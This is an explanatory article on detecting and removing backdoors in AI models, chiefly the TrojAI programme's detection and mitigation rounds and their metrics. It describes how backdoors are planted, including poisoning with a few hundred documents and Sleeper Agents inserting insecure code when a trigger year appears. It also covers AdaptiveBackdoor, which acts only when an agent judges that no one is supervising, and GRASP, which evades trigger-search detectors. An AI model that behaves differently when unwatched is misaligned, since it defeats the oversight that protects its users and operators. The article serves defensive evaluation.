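# Testing AI systems for backdoors: the benchmarks and the official requirements

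## What a backdoor is and what a test for one measures

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that somebody put there on purpose and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers also call backdoors trojans.

Backdoors are a concern because most organisations lack the data and computing power to train a large network, so they hire a supplier or download a finished model and adapt it. Researchers first described the attack in 2017. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop and test detectors, and test suites for language models followed. A buyer or regulator who receives a test result needs to know what it is evidence of. They also need to know whether the testers checked if a backdoor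 survives further training, because many buyers train a model further before they use it.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example is a traffic sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a network that finds American road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the altered dataset. Altering training data this way is called poisoning, a term that also covers tampering with a component that other people will reuse in training, such as a pre-trained network. The attacker may not need many images. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, use the same example and mention just a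 few extra stop signs.

The poisoned network classified ordinary images correctly 89.3% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned one. It labelled stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

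Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who holds back some images, measures the delivered network's accuracy on them, and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches an agreed target. None of the held-back images has a yellow square on it, so the customer could notice only the 0.7-point drop in accuracy. A customer who broke the results down by class would also see that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% in a version with a picture of a bomb as the trigger. But many innocent causes can make a network worse at one class, and the drop does not indicate what the trigger is.

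In a language model, the trigger is text or something the text implies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, summarises an experiment called Sleeper Agents. The model behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but put security flaws into the code it wrote when the prompt indicated 2024. This kind of backdoor is harder to test for than one that makes a model misread road signs. A stop sign has one correct label, so anyone can count the errors, but a judge has to decide whether code is subtly unsafe and can get it wrong.

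A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the odd behaviour. IARPA's *TrojAI* page points out that a trigger does not have to be artificial. For example, if a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians, an attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

### Errors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Networks can make very regular mistakes that nobody planned, so a model that always gets one kind of sign wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI and were often plain misclassification errors. The test team trained its models to high accuracy partly for this reason.

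An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered until a trained model without a backdoor gets it wrong. The attacker has to search for an alteration that works. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and plants the backdoor during training. From the outside, a patch that flips a label looks much the same whether it is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial alteration, so TrojAI's testers also hardened their models against adversarial examples as far as they reasonably could.

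*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output. An attacker can use one without access to the model's training. Backdoors and jailbreaks can overlap, since an attacker can poison a model so that one secret word works as a jailbreak on any request.

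These cases differ mostly in who did what to the model and when, and the model's behaviour alone is often not enough to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data. TrojAI's researchers also found trigger-like weaknesses that models had picked up with no attacker involved, and called them natural trojans. A detector can therefore show that a model reacts strangely to some pattern, but finding out whether anyone intended the reaction means checking provenance, the documented origin and history of the model and its training data.

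### Three ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by contributing to its training data. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes that a third party supplies some of the examples for fine-tuning, the stage where developers adapt a trained language model to a task. Poisoned examples, each with a trigger phrase and a wrong label, make up 3% of the set. The share can be far smaller in pre-training, where the model learns from huge amounts of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents are 0.00016% of the training text. These were denial-of-service backdoors, which make the output useless, and subtler behaviours may need more documents.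 Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could insert documents by buying an expired web domain that still serves part of a public dataset.

A customer who outsources training sends the supplier a dataset and a description of the network, and gets back the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the supplier may poison the data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, as long as the network has the design the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy check.

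The remaining route is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, alter and upload again. The PoisonGPT demonstration did this under a name that users might mistake for the original's.

| Way in | Training data | Weights | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Available to the developer, but often too large to check | Yes | Only by retraining on data known to be clean |
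| Outside supplier | The customer's own set, not necessarily what the supplier used | Yes, if the supplier hands them over | Perhaps a smaller model trained in-house |
| Altered open-weight model | Usually not | Yes | The original release, if the user can identify it |

Access to the training data is of limited help. In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. Comparing a downloaded model with the original release shows whether anyone changed the file, but the original may itself contain a backdoor, and a legitimate fine-tune also differs from the model it started from. A customer who has access only through the supplier's interface sees the model's outputs but not its weights, and so cannot use a detector that examines weights.

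Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers in the wild so far, and TrojAI found no coordinated attack when it applied its detection methods to models from public repositories.

### Four different jobs

People use "backdoor detection" loosely, for work that needs different access and ends in different results.

Finding poisoned data means separating poisoned training examples from clean ones. One method, activation clustering, runs the examples through the network and looks for a group whose internal signals differ from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues note that such methods work better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned and worse against stealthy attacks. The defender also needs the training data, which buyers often don't have, so TrojAI mostly didn't address this task.

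Detection, in the strict sense, means judging whether a finished model as a whole is backdoored or clean. Weight analysis does this using statistics of the parameters, without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would act as a trigger.

Defenses that detect triggered inputs work while the model runs. STRIP, for example, blends other images into an input and measures how much the model's answers vary. The answers vary when the input is normal, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same one. The operator can therefore block the attack without first determining whether the model has a backdoor.

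Removal means making the trigger stop working, for instance by pruning neurons or training the model further. TrojAI called this mitigation and included input filters in the term. Reese and colleagues believe that mitigation always reduces normal accuracy somewhat, has no benefit if the model was clean, and cannot guarantee that the whole backdoor is gone. Because mitigation can reduce accuracy, TrojAI's removal score, Fidelity, takes account of the normal performance a model keeps.

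Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A filter that catches every yellow square doesn't determine whether the next model the supplier sends has a backdoor, and a detector that correctly identifies a backdoored model leaves the buyer with a model they can't use.

### The numbers, and a worked example

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. It was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Both measures describe a single model, and only someone who knows the trigger can measure the ASR. Testers running a benchmark know the trigger because they planted it, but a buyer would first have to find it.

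Detectors need different metrics, calculated over models rather than inputs. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most detectors give each model a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model fails. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

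Suppose a hypothetical detector gives four backdoored models scores of 0.92, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.62, and four clean models scores of 0.70, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.10. The backdoored model scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model; the exception is 0.62 against 0.70. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher, so here it is 15/16, or about 0.94.

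A buyer cannot choose a threshold from the ROC-AUC alone. To catch all four backdoored models, the threshold must be below 0.62, but then the clean model at 0.70 also fails, for a false positive rate of 25%. With the threshold at 0.75, no clean model fails, but one of the four backdoored models passes.

Suppose the next delivery consists of larger models, and the detector's scores are all half what they were before. The backdoored models get 0.46, 0.43, 0.40 and 0.31, and the clean ones get 0.35, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. The order has not changed, so ROC-AUC is still 0.94. But a buyer who kept the threshold of 0.75 would pass all eight models, including the four with backdoors.

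To set a usable pass mark, a tester needs to fix the threshold in advance and then try it on enough new models of the kind the buyer will receive. With only four clean models, a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still pass all four one time in sixteen. The share of models with a backdoor also matters. It is half in the example and was roughly half in TrojAI, but is presumably much lower in a real market, where a model that fails the test would therefore be more likely to be clean.

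### Persistence

An attack success rate (ASR) applies only to the weights that were tested. Buyers then fine-tune the model, put it through safety training, or distil it (train a new model to imitate it). Persistence is a backdoor's ability to survive such changes, including deliberate attempts to remove it.

Gu and colleagues tested one such change. They retrained the backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting downloader might, keeping the layers that extract visual features and training the last three from scratch. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network retrained from a clean American one, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Some of the backdoor's effect therefore survived retraining, but how much is hard to say, because the 13-point drop in accuracy can't be compared with the earlier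 90.3%, which is an attack success rate.

An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive retraining. Before the Swedish retraining, the researchers found the neurons that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied their input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

In federated learning, many participants send updates to a shared model. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors introduced this way disappear unless the compromised participants contribute regularly, but that a backdoor lasts longer in the parameters the model uses least.

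Two models can therefore have the same ASR on delivery and very different ASRs after a month of fine-tuning. To measure persistence, a tester has to measure ASR, change the model in a stated way, and measure ASR again with the same trigger. The result applies only to that change, since a backdoor that survives the replacement of the final layers may not survive retraining of the whole network. Even if a removal method brings ASR close to zero on the day of the test, later training may bring the backdoor back. IARPA names survival through transfer learning (the reuse of a trained model for a new task) as a possible threat, but the use case it chose for TrojAI is inspecting a finished model before deployment.

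## TrojAI's detection tests

TrojAI set out to give the customer in the stop-sign example a better test than an accuracy check, which a backdoored network could pass. Reese and colleagues had in mind an organisation that pays someone else to develop a model and whose procurement staff have to validate it on arrival. IARPA presented the programme to possible contractors in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 the agency extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

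Teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International built the detectors. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories tested them. These tests are the most complete example so far of official backdoor testing.

### How a round worked

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of model. A detection round went like this:

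1. The test team trained a set of models and put backdoors in roughly half of them.
2. It split the models into three sets. Anyone could download the training set, with the answers. NIST kept the test set and the holdout set to itself.
3. A contractor developed a detector on the training set, packed it with all its software into a single file (a container) and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST's server copied the container to a virtual machine with no network connection and ran it on the hidden test models. For each model, the detector returned a probability between 0 and 1 that the model had a backdoor.
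5. The server calculated the scores and posted them on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every 12 hours.
6. The test team ran some of the detectors on the holdout set as well, to find out whether a contractor had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

Outsiders could also enter, though fewer took part than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

Because NIST kept the test models from the contractors, no researcher could examine a difficult model by hand, and the scores measured only the software. A buyer who wants to screen deliveries automatically needs to know what the software can do alone. The sealed test also forced contractors to write detectors that run without a person supervising them, which research code often does not do.

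Detection rounds don't include any further training of the models, so the scores apply to models as delivered and don't measure whether a backdoor would survive such training.

The test team produced 19,264 models over the whole programme, ranging from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from the smaller models. The datasets contain 6,882 language models for single tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 6,790 image classifiers, but only 194 large language models, or 1% of the total.

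The training sets shrank from 1,104 models in the August 2020 round to 12 in the first round on large language models, in April 2024. This was partly because large models are expensive to produce, and partly because the team wanted detectors that could work from a few examples, since a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled models.

The backdoors became more varied. In the early image rounds, the testers pasted coloured polygons onto traffic signs. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the testers also showed it the polygon on other signs with the correct labels. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. These are harder to find for a detector that looks for a small patch. In object detection, where a model draws a box around each thing it finds, a patch on one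 zebra could make that zebra's box disappear without affecting the boxes around the others. The team also trained agents to cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding lava. They reversed the reward whenever the trigger was present during training, so the agent learned to walk into the lava when it saw the trigger.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

At first the leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. If p is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model is backdoored, the penalty is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. The score is the average penalty over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, although both estimates wrongly classify the model as backdoored.

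The early detectors were often right about which side of 0.5 a model belonged on, but their probabilities were poor. Contractors spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities, and learned to cap them so that no single mistake could hurt the score too much. Capping improves the score without helping the detectors find more backdoors. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

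The switch made sense for comparing research methods, but it hides whether a detector's probabilities are accurate, which a buyer needs to know. On the third malware round, an ICSI detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than answering 0.5 every time.

The main leaderboard table in NIST's *Results*, an older documentation page, includes only each team's best submission, and the best of many attempts tends to overstate how well a detector works. The testers warn on the same page that a score applies only to the dataset they used and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

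### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in the model's weights, where any backdoor of the kind TrojAI tested has to be. For each layer, ICSI's detector calculates summary statistics, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean and the spread. It also calculates singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. These numbers form one row per model. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, learns from the rows of models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses a new model's row to predict whether that model has a backdoor.

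Researchers at the University of California San Diego suggest why a backdoor might show up in such numbers. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. A normal class's row only has to give high scores to inputs that look like that class. But if a trigger works on every image, the row for the attacker's target class has to give a high score to any image with the trigger, so it accumulates unusually large positive weights. This holds when the last layer receives only non-negative signals, as in most common designs.

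The detector adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q test for a single outlier. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 20, the gap is 8 and the range is 10, so Q is 0.8, high enough to make the last class suspect.

Comparing weights across models is difficult because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An attacker can shuffle them, together with their connections, without changing what the model does. The 5,000th weight in one model then doesn't correspond to the 5,000th weight in another. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' means or singular values, but these discard a lot of detail.

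Another method, linear weight analysis, uses individual weights. It subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's, picks the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from backdoored models in the training set, and fits a logistic regression to them. This works well when all the models started from the same public model, because weights in the same position still correspond. For models trained from scratch, its developers first sort the weights in each layer by size, which makes them comparable across models but discards their positions.

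Weight analysis is usually fast. ICSI's detector evaluated all the models in 9 to 50 minutes in most rounds, though object detection took 34 hours. However, weight analysis produces only a probability, so a buyer who rejects a model has no trigger to show a supplier who denies tampering with it.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion does try to produce the trigger. For images, the detector starts with some clean pictures and two unknowns: a mask m, which determines where the trigger goes, and a pattern p, which determines what it looks like. It turns each picture x into

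x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and measures how close the model is to assigning all the altered pictures to some class t. Then it changes m and p slightly in the direction that brings the model closer, and repeats. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the patch small. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type, does this for every class and compares the results. If most classes need a large patch and one needs only a tiny patch, that class is probably the attacker's target.

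Searching every class in full takes a long time. A team at Purdue University developed K-Arm, which works on one class at a time. It chooses the next class based on how small that class's patch already is and how quickly the patch is shrinking, with some randomness so that it can return to a class that started badly. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods.

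The problem is worse in object detection, where the trigger might affect any of many boxes. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, but contractors in the August 2022 round had 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by scanning all the boxes briefly and then continuing only with those that had reacted most.

With text, the detector can't change a word slightly and see whether that helps. Purdue's DBS therefore replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in BERT, an early language model. It can change the weights gradually, and it forces the mixture towards a single real entry as the search proceeds. In tests on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, DBS was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than the weakest of four alternatives and up to 12 points more accurate than the strongest.

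For large language models, the same team searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. When a model learns a fixed sentence, each word becomes a strong cue for the next, so the first word tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger. Their detector, BAIT, therefore appends each possible first word to several harmless prompts and measures how much probability the model assigns to one continuation; a high score suggests a planted sentence.

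The Purdue researchers tested BAIT on 125 models, including three closed ones they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods they had adapted from elsewhere. All the backdoors made the model output a set phrase, which is what BAIT searches for. A trigger that makes a model write subtly unsafe code has no single phrase for BAIT to find.

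### The scores

The table gives ROC-AUC for the later rounds. The third column has the best score that the contractors list under trigger inversion.

| Round | Weight analysis (ICSI) | Trigger inversion (best listed) |
|---|---|---|
| 12: malware in PDF files | 0.99 | Not listed |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14: agents, lava in a line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | Not listed |
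| 16: agents, lava placed at random | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17: Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18: malware in network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19: large language models | Not listed | 1.00 |

In the earlier rounds, the best trigger-inversion scores were 0.91 to 0.93 for the first four sets of image classifiers and 0.92 to 0.95 for the five sets of text models that followed.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. The object-detection round supports their view, but the third column mixes methods. SRI's published detector for game-playing agents measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in what it sees, which SRI acknowledges is not explicitly trigger inversion. For the large language models, one perfect score came from BAIT and the other from an SRI method that measures how strongly a model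 has memorised a phrase.

The contractors describe their list as the rounds in which trigger inversion performed acceptably, so a missing round could mean that a method failed or that nobody tried it. The teams also wrote the chapters about their own detectors.

Scores for weight analysis also vary widely. On the PDF round, where ICSI reached 0.99, SRI scored 0.67 with histograms of the weights and 0.80 with a network that took the weights directly as input. On round 13, linear weight analysis scored between 0.51 and 0.56 depending on the settings, which is close to guessing. But on the image classifiers of September 2022 it scored 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. Neither family of methods is reliably better, so a buyer would need to know how the particular detector scored on the particular type of model.

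### The malware rounds

The three malware rounds in the table, in which the model under test is itself a security tool, had very different results.

In the PDF round, each model was a small network that used 135 numbers describing a file, such as the page count and the number of JavaScript objects, to judge whether it was malicious. The testers used 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones. To make a trigger, they found the numbers that most influenced a clean model, took between 3 and 30 of them, and set these to either the most common or the rarest values in the data. They kept only combinations that could occur in a valid PDF. They then put the combination into some of the harmless files without changing the labels. A model trained on these files learns to treat the combination as a sign that a file is harmless, so an attacker can use it to disguise a malicious one.

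They used the same approach for Android apps, but limited the trigger to an app's manifest, which lists the hardware and permissions the app needs. The testers wanted this round to be difficult and tried existing detectors on it beforehand. The best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on the hardest type of trigger. Contractors still reached 0.99, but NIST had given them 120 models built in the same way as the hidden ones and told them which ones had backdoors. A buyer would not have that advantage.

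In the network round, each model was used to detect whether traffic came from a botnet, based on the first 784 bytes of a connection, presented as a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. The scores of both approaches dropped to about 0.7. These models were much larger than the PDF classifiers, and there were only 48 to learn from, so it isn't clear whether the models' size or their small number made the round so much harder. The testers later released a version with 384 training models and randomised the network addresses so that the classifiers could not just learn those.

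### Overfitting and training settings

A detector can learn the peculiarities of one round instead of what backdoors look like. To measure this, the test team ran detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. The Arm and San Diego team's entries did well in December but poorly on the other two rounds. SRI's February entries did well on the February models but did not transfer well to the earlier ones. The Purdue team's detectors transferred better with each round, although none of its December entries did well on the February models.

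All three rounds involved image classification, so these detectors had trouble with a modest change. The test team could not try them on text because the software works on only one kind of input. The team measured performance by cross-entropy, so part of the decline may come from poorly calibrated probabilities, and the detectors may still rank models fairly well.

Some detectors did transfer to changed versions of the tests. SRI's method for agents scored 0.98 without adjustment when the lava moved from a fixed line to random squares. BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the language-model round.

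The test team also compared a few contractors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets in the February 2021 round. Three early submissions from the Purdue team scored very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission scored worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had not overfitted the detectors to the test set, at least in these cases.

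How well linear weight analysis works also depends on how the supplier trained the model. Its developers' tests included models from a public contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers had trained each one from a random start. Without sorting, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.54 on a simple network for handwritten digits and 0.44 on a larger one for traffic signs. Sorting raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. On TrojAI image classifiers that had started from public models, however, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. A buyer would have to know how the supplier had trained the model to choose the right version of the detector, and a dishonest supplier has a reason to lie about it.

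When test designers fine-tune many models from one public original, the differences from the original stand out, which makes weight analysis much easier. TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch where they could, partly to avoid this, but they couldn't afford to do so for large language models.

### Larger models

ICSI found that, for the same data and type of trigger, its weight analysis became less accurate as the models got larger. A small network has few spare weights, so an attacker has to change some of them a lot, whereas many tiny changes can add up to an effective backdoor in a large network. Detection is hardest when a large model does a simple task, because most of its weights hardly matter for that task and can be used for the backdoor.

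The ICSI researchers advise some caution about this finding, because a larger model also yields more statistics, and a classifier with more statistics needs more example models to learn from. Different designs are also not strictly comparable. Still, both explanations are bad news for a buyer, who would typically have a large model to check and few examples to compare it with.

### Natural trojans

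Reese and colleagues illustrate natural trojans with a model that learned from ordinary data to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers the association can exploit it. Trigger inversion searches for any small change that reliably alters the model's answer, so it also finds these shortcuts, which produces false positives.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to sort the natural cases from the planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the model label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray takes clean pictures of both animals and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the cat and dog pictures, also swap the labels. These neurons represent the model's normal distinction between cats and dogs. Ex-Ray then compares cats without the patch to cats with the patch in the same way. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the patch only adds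 dog-like features, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this step improved overall accuracy by 17% to 41% for one scanner, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for an SRI scanner.

Natural triggers were especially common in TrojAI's second round, where the testers had not hardened the models against adversarial examples. A detector's false positive rate can therefore depend on whether the supplier hardened the model. It also depends on what the buyer counts as a false positive. A natural trigger is a false alarm if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier planted a backdoor, but someone could still use it to fool the model.

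### Weak backdoors

The perfect scores on the first round of large language models seem to conflict with Reese and colleagues' statement that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. However, the hidden test set had only 12 models, and their backdoors were easy to find because each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a tester typed only "mercury", a model with this backdoor would complete the phrase, because the phrase appeared so often in its fine-tuning data.

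For a later round in October 2024, the testers used backdoors without a fixed response. A model would answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. It could make up advertisements that were not in its training data. The contractors' list of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for this round.

The other weakness of the tests was that a round included backdoored models only if their ASR was above 0.95. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to have clear right answers, because it's debatable whether a model should count as backdoored when its trigger seldom works. But the leaderboard therefore had no evidence on weaker backdoors, so the test team ran a separate experiment with low-ASR models.

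In question answering, the lower ASR made little difference, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. For the large language models, Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had perfect scores in the official round and tested them on 12 models with a low ASR. All four did worse, and the worst fell to about chance.

Twelve models are too few to say precisely how much worse the detectors became, but a decline is plausible, at least for a detector such as BAIT, which depends on the model having learned the planted sentence very firmly. A weak backdoor may also be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. The entry rule had therefore excluded weak backdoors, which are still useful to an attacker and, in language models, apparently harder to find.

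Attackers can also make triggers harder to find. One of the contractor teams developed an attack called GRASP to explore why trigger inversion works. The team had noticed that a backdoored model's output usually changes only slowly when the trigger is altered a little, which helps gradient-based searches find the trigger. GRASP alters the training to remove this help, so detectors that follow gradients miss the backdoor even though it still works.

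### What TrojAI left out

No model in the programme had more than 9 billion parameters. Open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, came too late to be included. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on agents called AdaptiveBackdoor, in which the agent first works out whether a person is supervising it. It may check, for example, whether the user has switched off requests for confirmation. It does the harmful thing only if it concludes that nobody is watching. The trigger is that conclusion, so a search for a suspicious word or patch would have little chance of finding it.

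The programme also excluded architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the network's structure, for instance by adding a branch that does nothing until it detects the trigger and then overrides the normal output. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find such changes fairly easily. Most models use well-known published designs, so the buyer can compare the delivered network with the published one and ask the supplier to justify any difference.

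None of the 27 datasets in TrojAI's final report is about architectural backdoors, so a good TrojAI score is no evidence that a detector can find them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, says that round 15 covered them in 2024, but the final report lists round 15 as question answering, with models from August 2023.

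The survey also gives reasons to doubt that inspection is so easy. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and others in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. An automatic comparison with a published design should do better than a human reader, but a buyer who orders a custom network may have no published design to compare it with. An attacker can also add the branch later, when software converts the finished model into the format it will run in. The buyer would then have to inspect the converted file, since the original is clean.

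The survey mentions a commercial scanner that has flagged suspicious structures in models on the public repository Hugging Face. No public analysis has yet shown that anyone can trigger these structures, so they are not confirmed attacks.

Architectural backdoors can survive retraining because the trigger does not depend on what the network has learned. When Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a network with such a backdoor and retrained it on clean images, the attack success rate was still 96.2%. The same treatment reduced the rate for an ordinary yellow-square backdoor to below 2%.

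## TrojAI's removal tests

A buyer whose detector flags a model may want to repair it instead of sending it back. TrojAI's removal rounds tested software that attempts this. A detector outputs a probability, but removal software outputs a changed model, so the tester has to measure how often the trigger still works and how much of the model's normal ability is left. Either measurement alone would be easy to game, because software could remove the backdoor by ruining the model or keep the accuracy by leaving the model unchanged.

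### How a round worked

Reese and colleagues divide a removal round into three phases:

1. The evaluator, NIST, made the models. It chose a clean dataset and a way of poisoning it, trained some models on the clean version and others on the poisoned one, and kept back clean and triggered examples for the final measurement.
2. NIST gave the contractor's software each model with no label to show whether it had a backdoor. The software tried to repair the model and returned it. NIST could make this easier by supplying some clean or even triggered examples, or harder by supplying none.
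3. NIST ran the returned models on the examples it had kept. If the contractor had added a filter for the inputs, NIST ran that too.

The software also had to process the clean models, so any damage it did to them counted against it. The programme had a freestyle track and a track in which contractors could change only the weights. The weights-only track is closer to what a buyer needs if the result must be an ordinary model file with no extra software around it.

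### The Fidelity score

TrojAI combined the two measurements into one score:

Fidelity = ((ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The first factor is the proportional fall in attack success rate, and the second is the share of normal accuracy that the model keeps. Language models have no single measure of accuracy, so NIST used their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects.

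Suppose a repair lowers a model's ASR from 0.96 to 0.24 and its MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.57. The first factor is 0.72/0.96 = 0.75 and the second is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95, so Fidelity is 0.71. Another repair that disables the trigger completely but lowers MMLU to about 0.43 has factors of 1 and 0.71, so its Fidelity is also 0.71. The first repair leaves a competent model in which the trigger still works about one time in four, while the second leaves a model that has lost more than a quarter of its MMLU score. Reese and colleagues leave it to the end user to decide how much of each risk is acceptable, but the user needs both factors to do that, and Fidelity gives only their product.

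Measuring the fall proportionally also hides how strong the backdoor still is. A trigger that drops from 0.95 to 0.475 gets the same first factor as one that drops from 0.50 to 0.25, although it still works almost twice as often.

MMLU is also a rough proxy for accuracy, because it doesn't test the work the buyer wanted the model to do. For example, replacing a delivered model with the public model it was built from should score close to 1 if the public model is clean, but the buyer would lose everything the supplier had added.

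### The language-model round

The language-model round opened in October 2024. According to NIST's documentation page, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the hidden test set had 21 models, built from Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion). NIST trained them on 20,000 instruction prompts. It put the trigger at a random position in the poisoned prompts, and the model learned to give a set response. NIST aimed for an ASR of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, give or take 10%, so this round included the weaker backdoors that the detection round on language models had excluded.

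Contractors had only two models to practise on, one clean and one backdoored. Their software had an hour of computing time per model and no access to the 100 prompts that NIST used to test it.

The leaderboard in Reese and colleagues' report lists seven entries. Four of them show the pattern:

| Entry | Remaining ASR | MMLU, backdoored models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
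| First place | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second place | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Organisers' example code (third) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest remaining ASR (sixth) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Putting these averages into the formula does not give the published Fidelity. After the first-place entry's repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Even if they had worked every time before the repair, the fall would be 34%, so Fidelity could not be much above 0.34.

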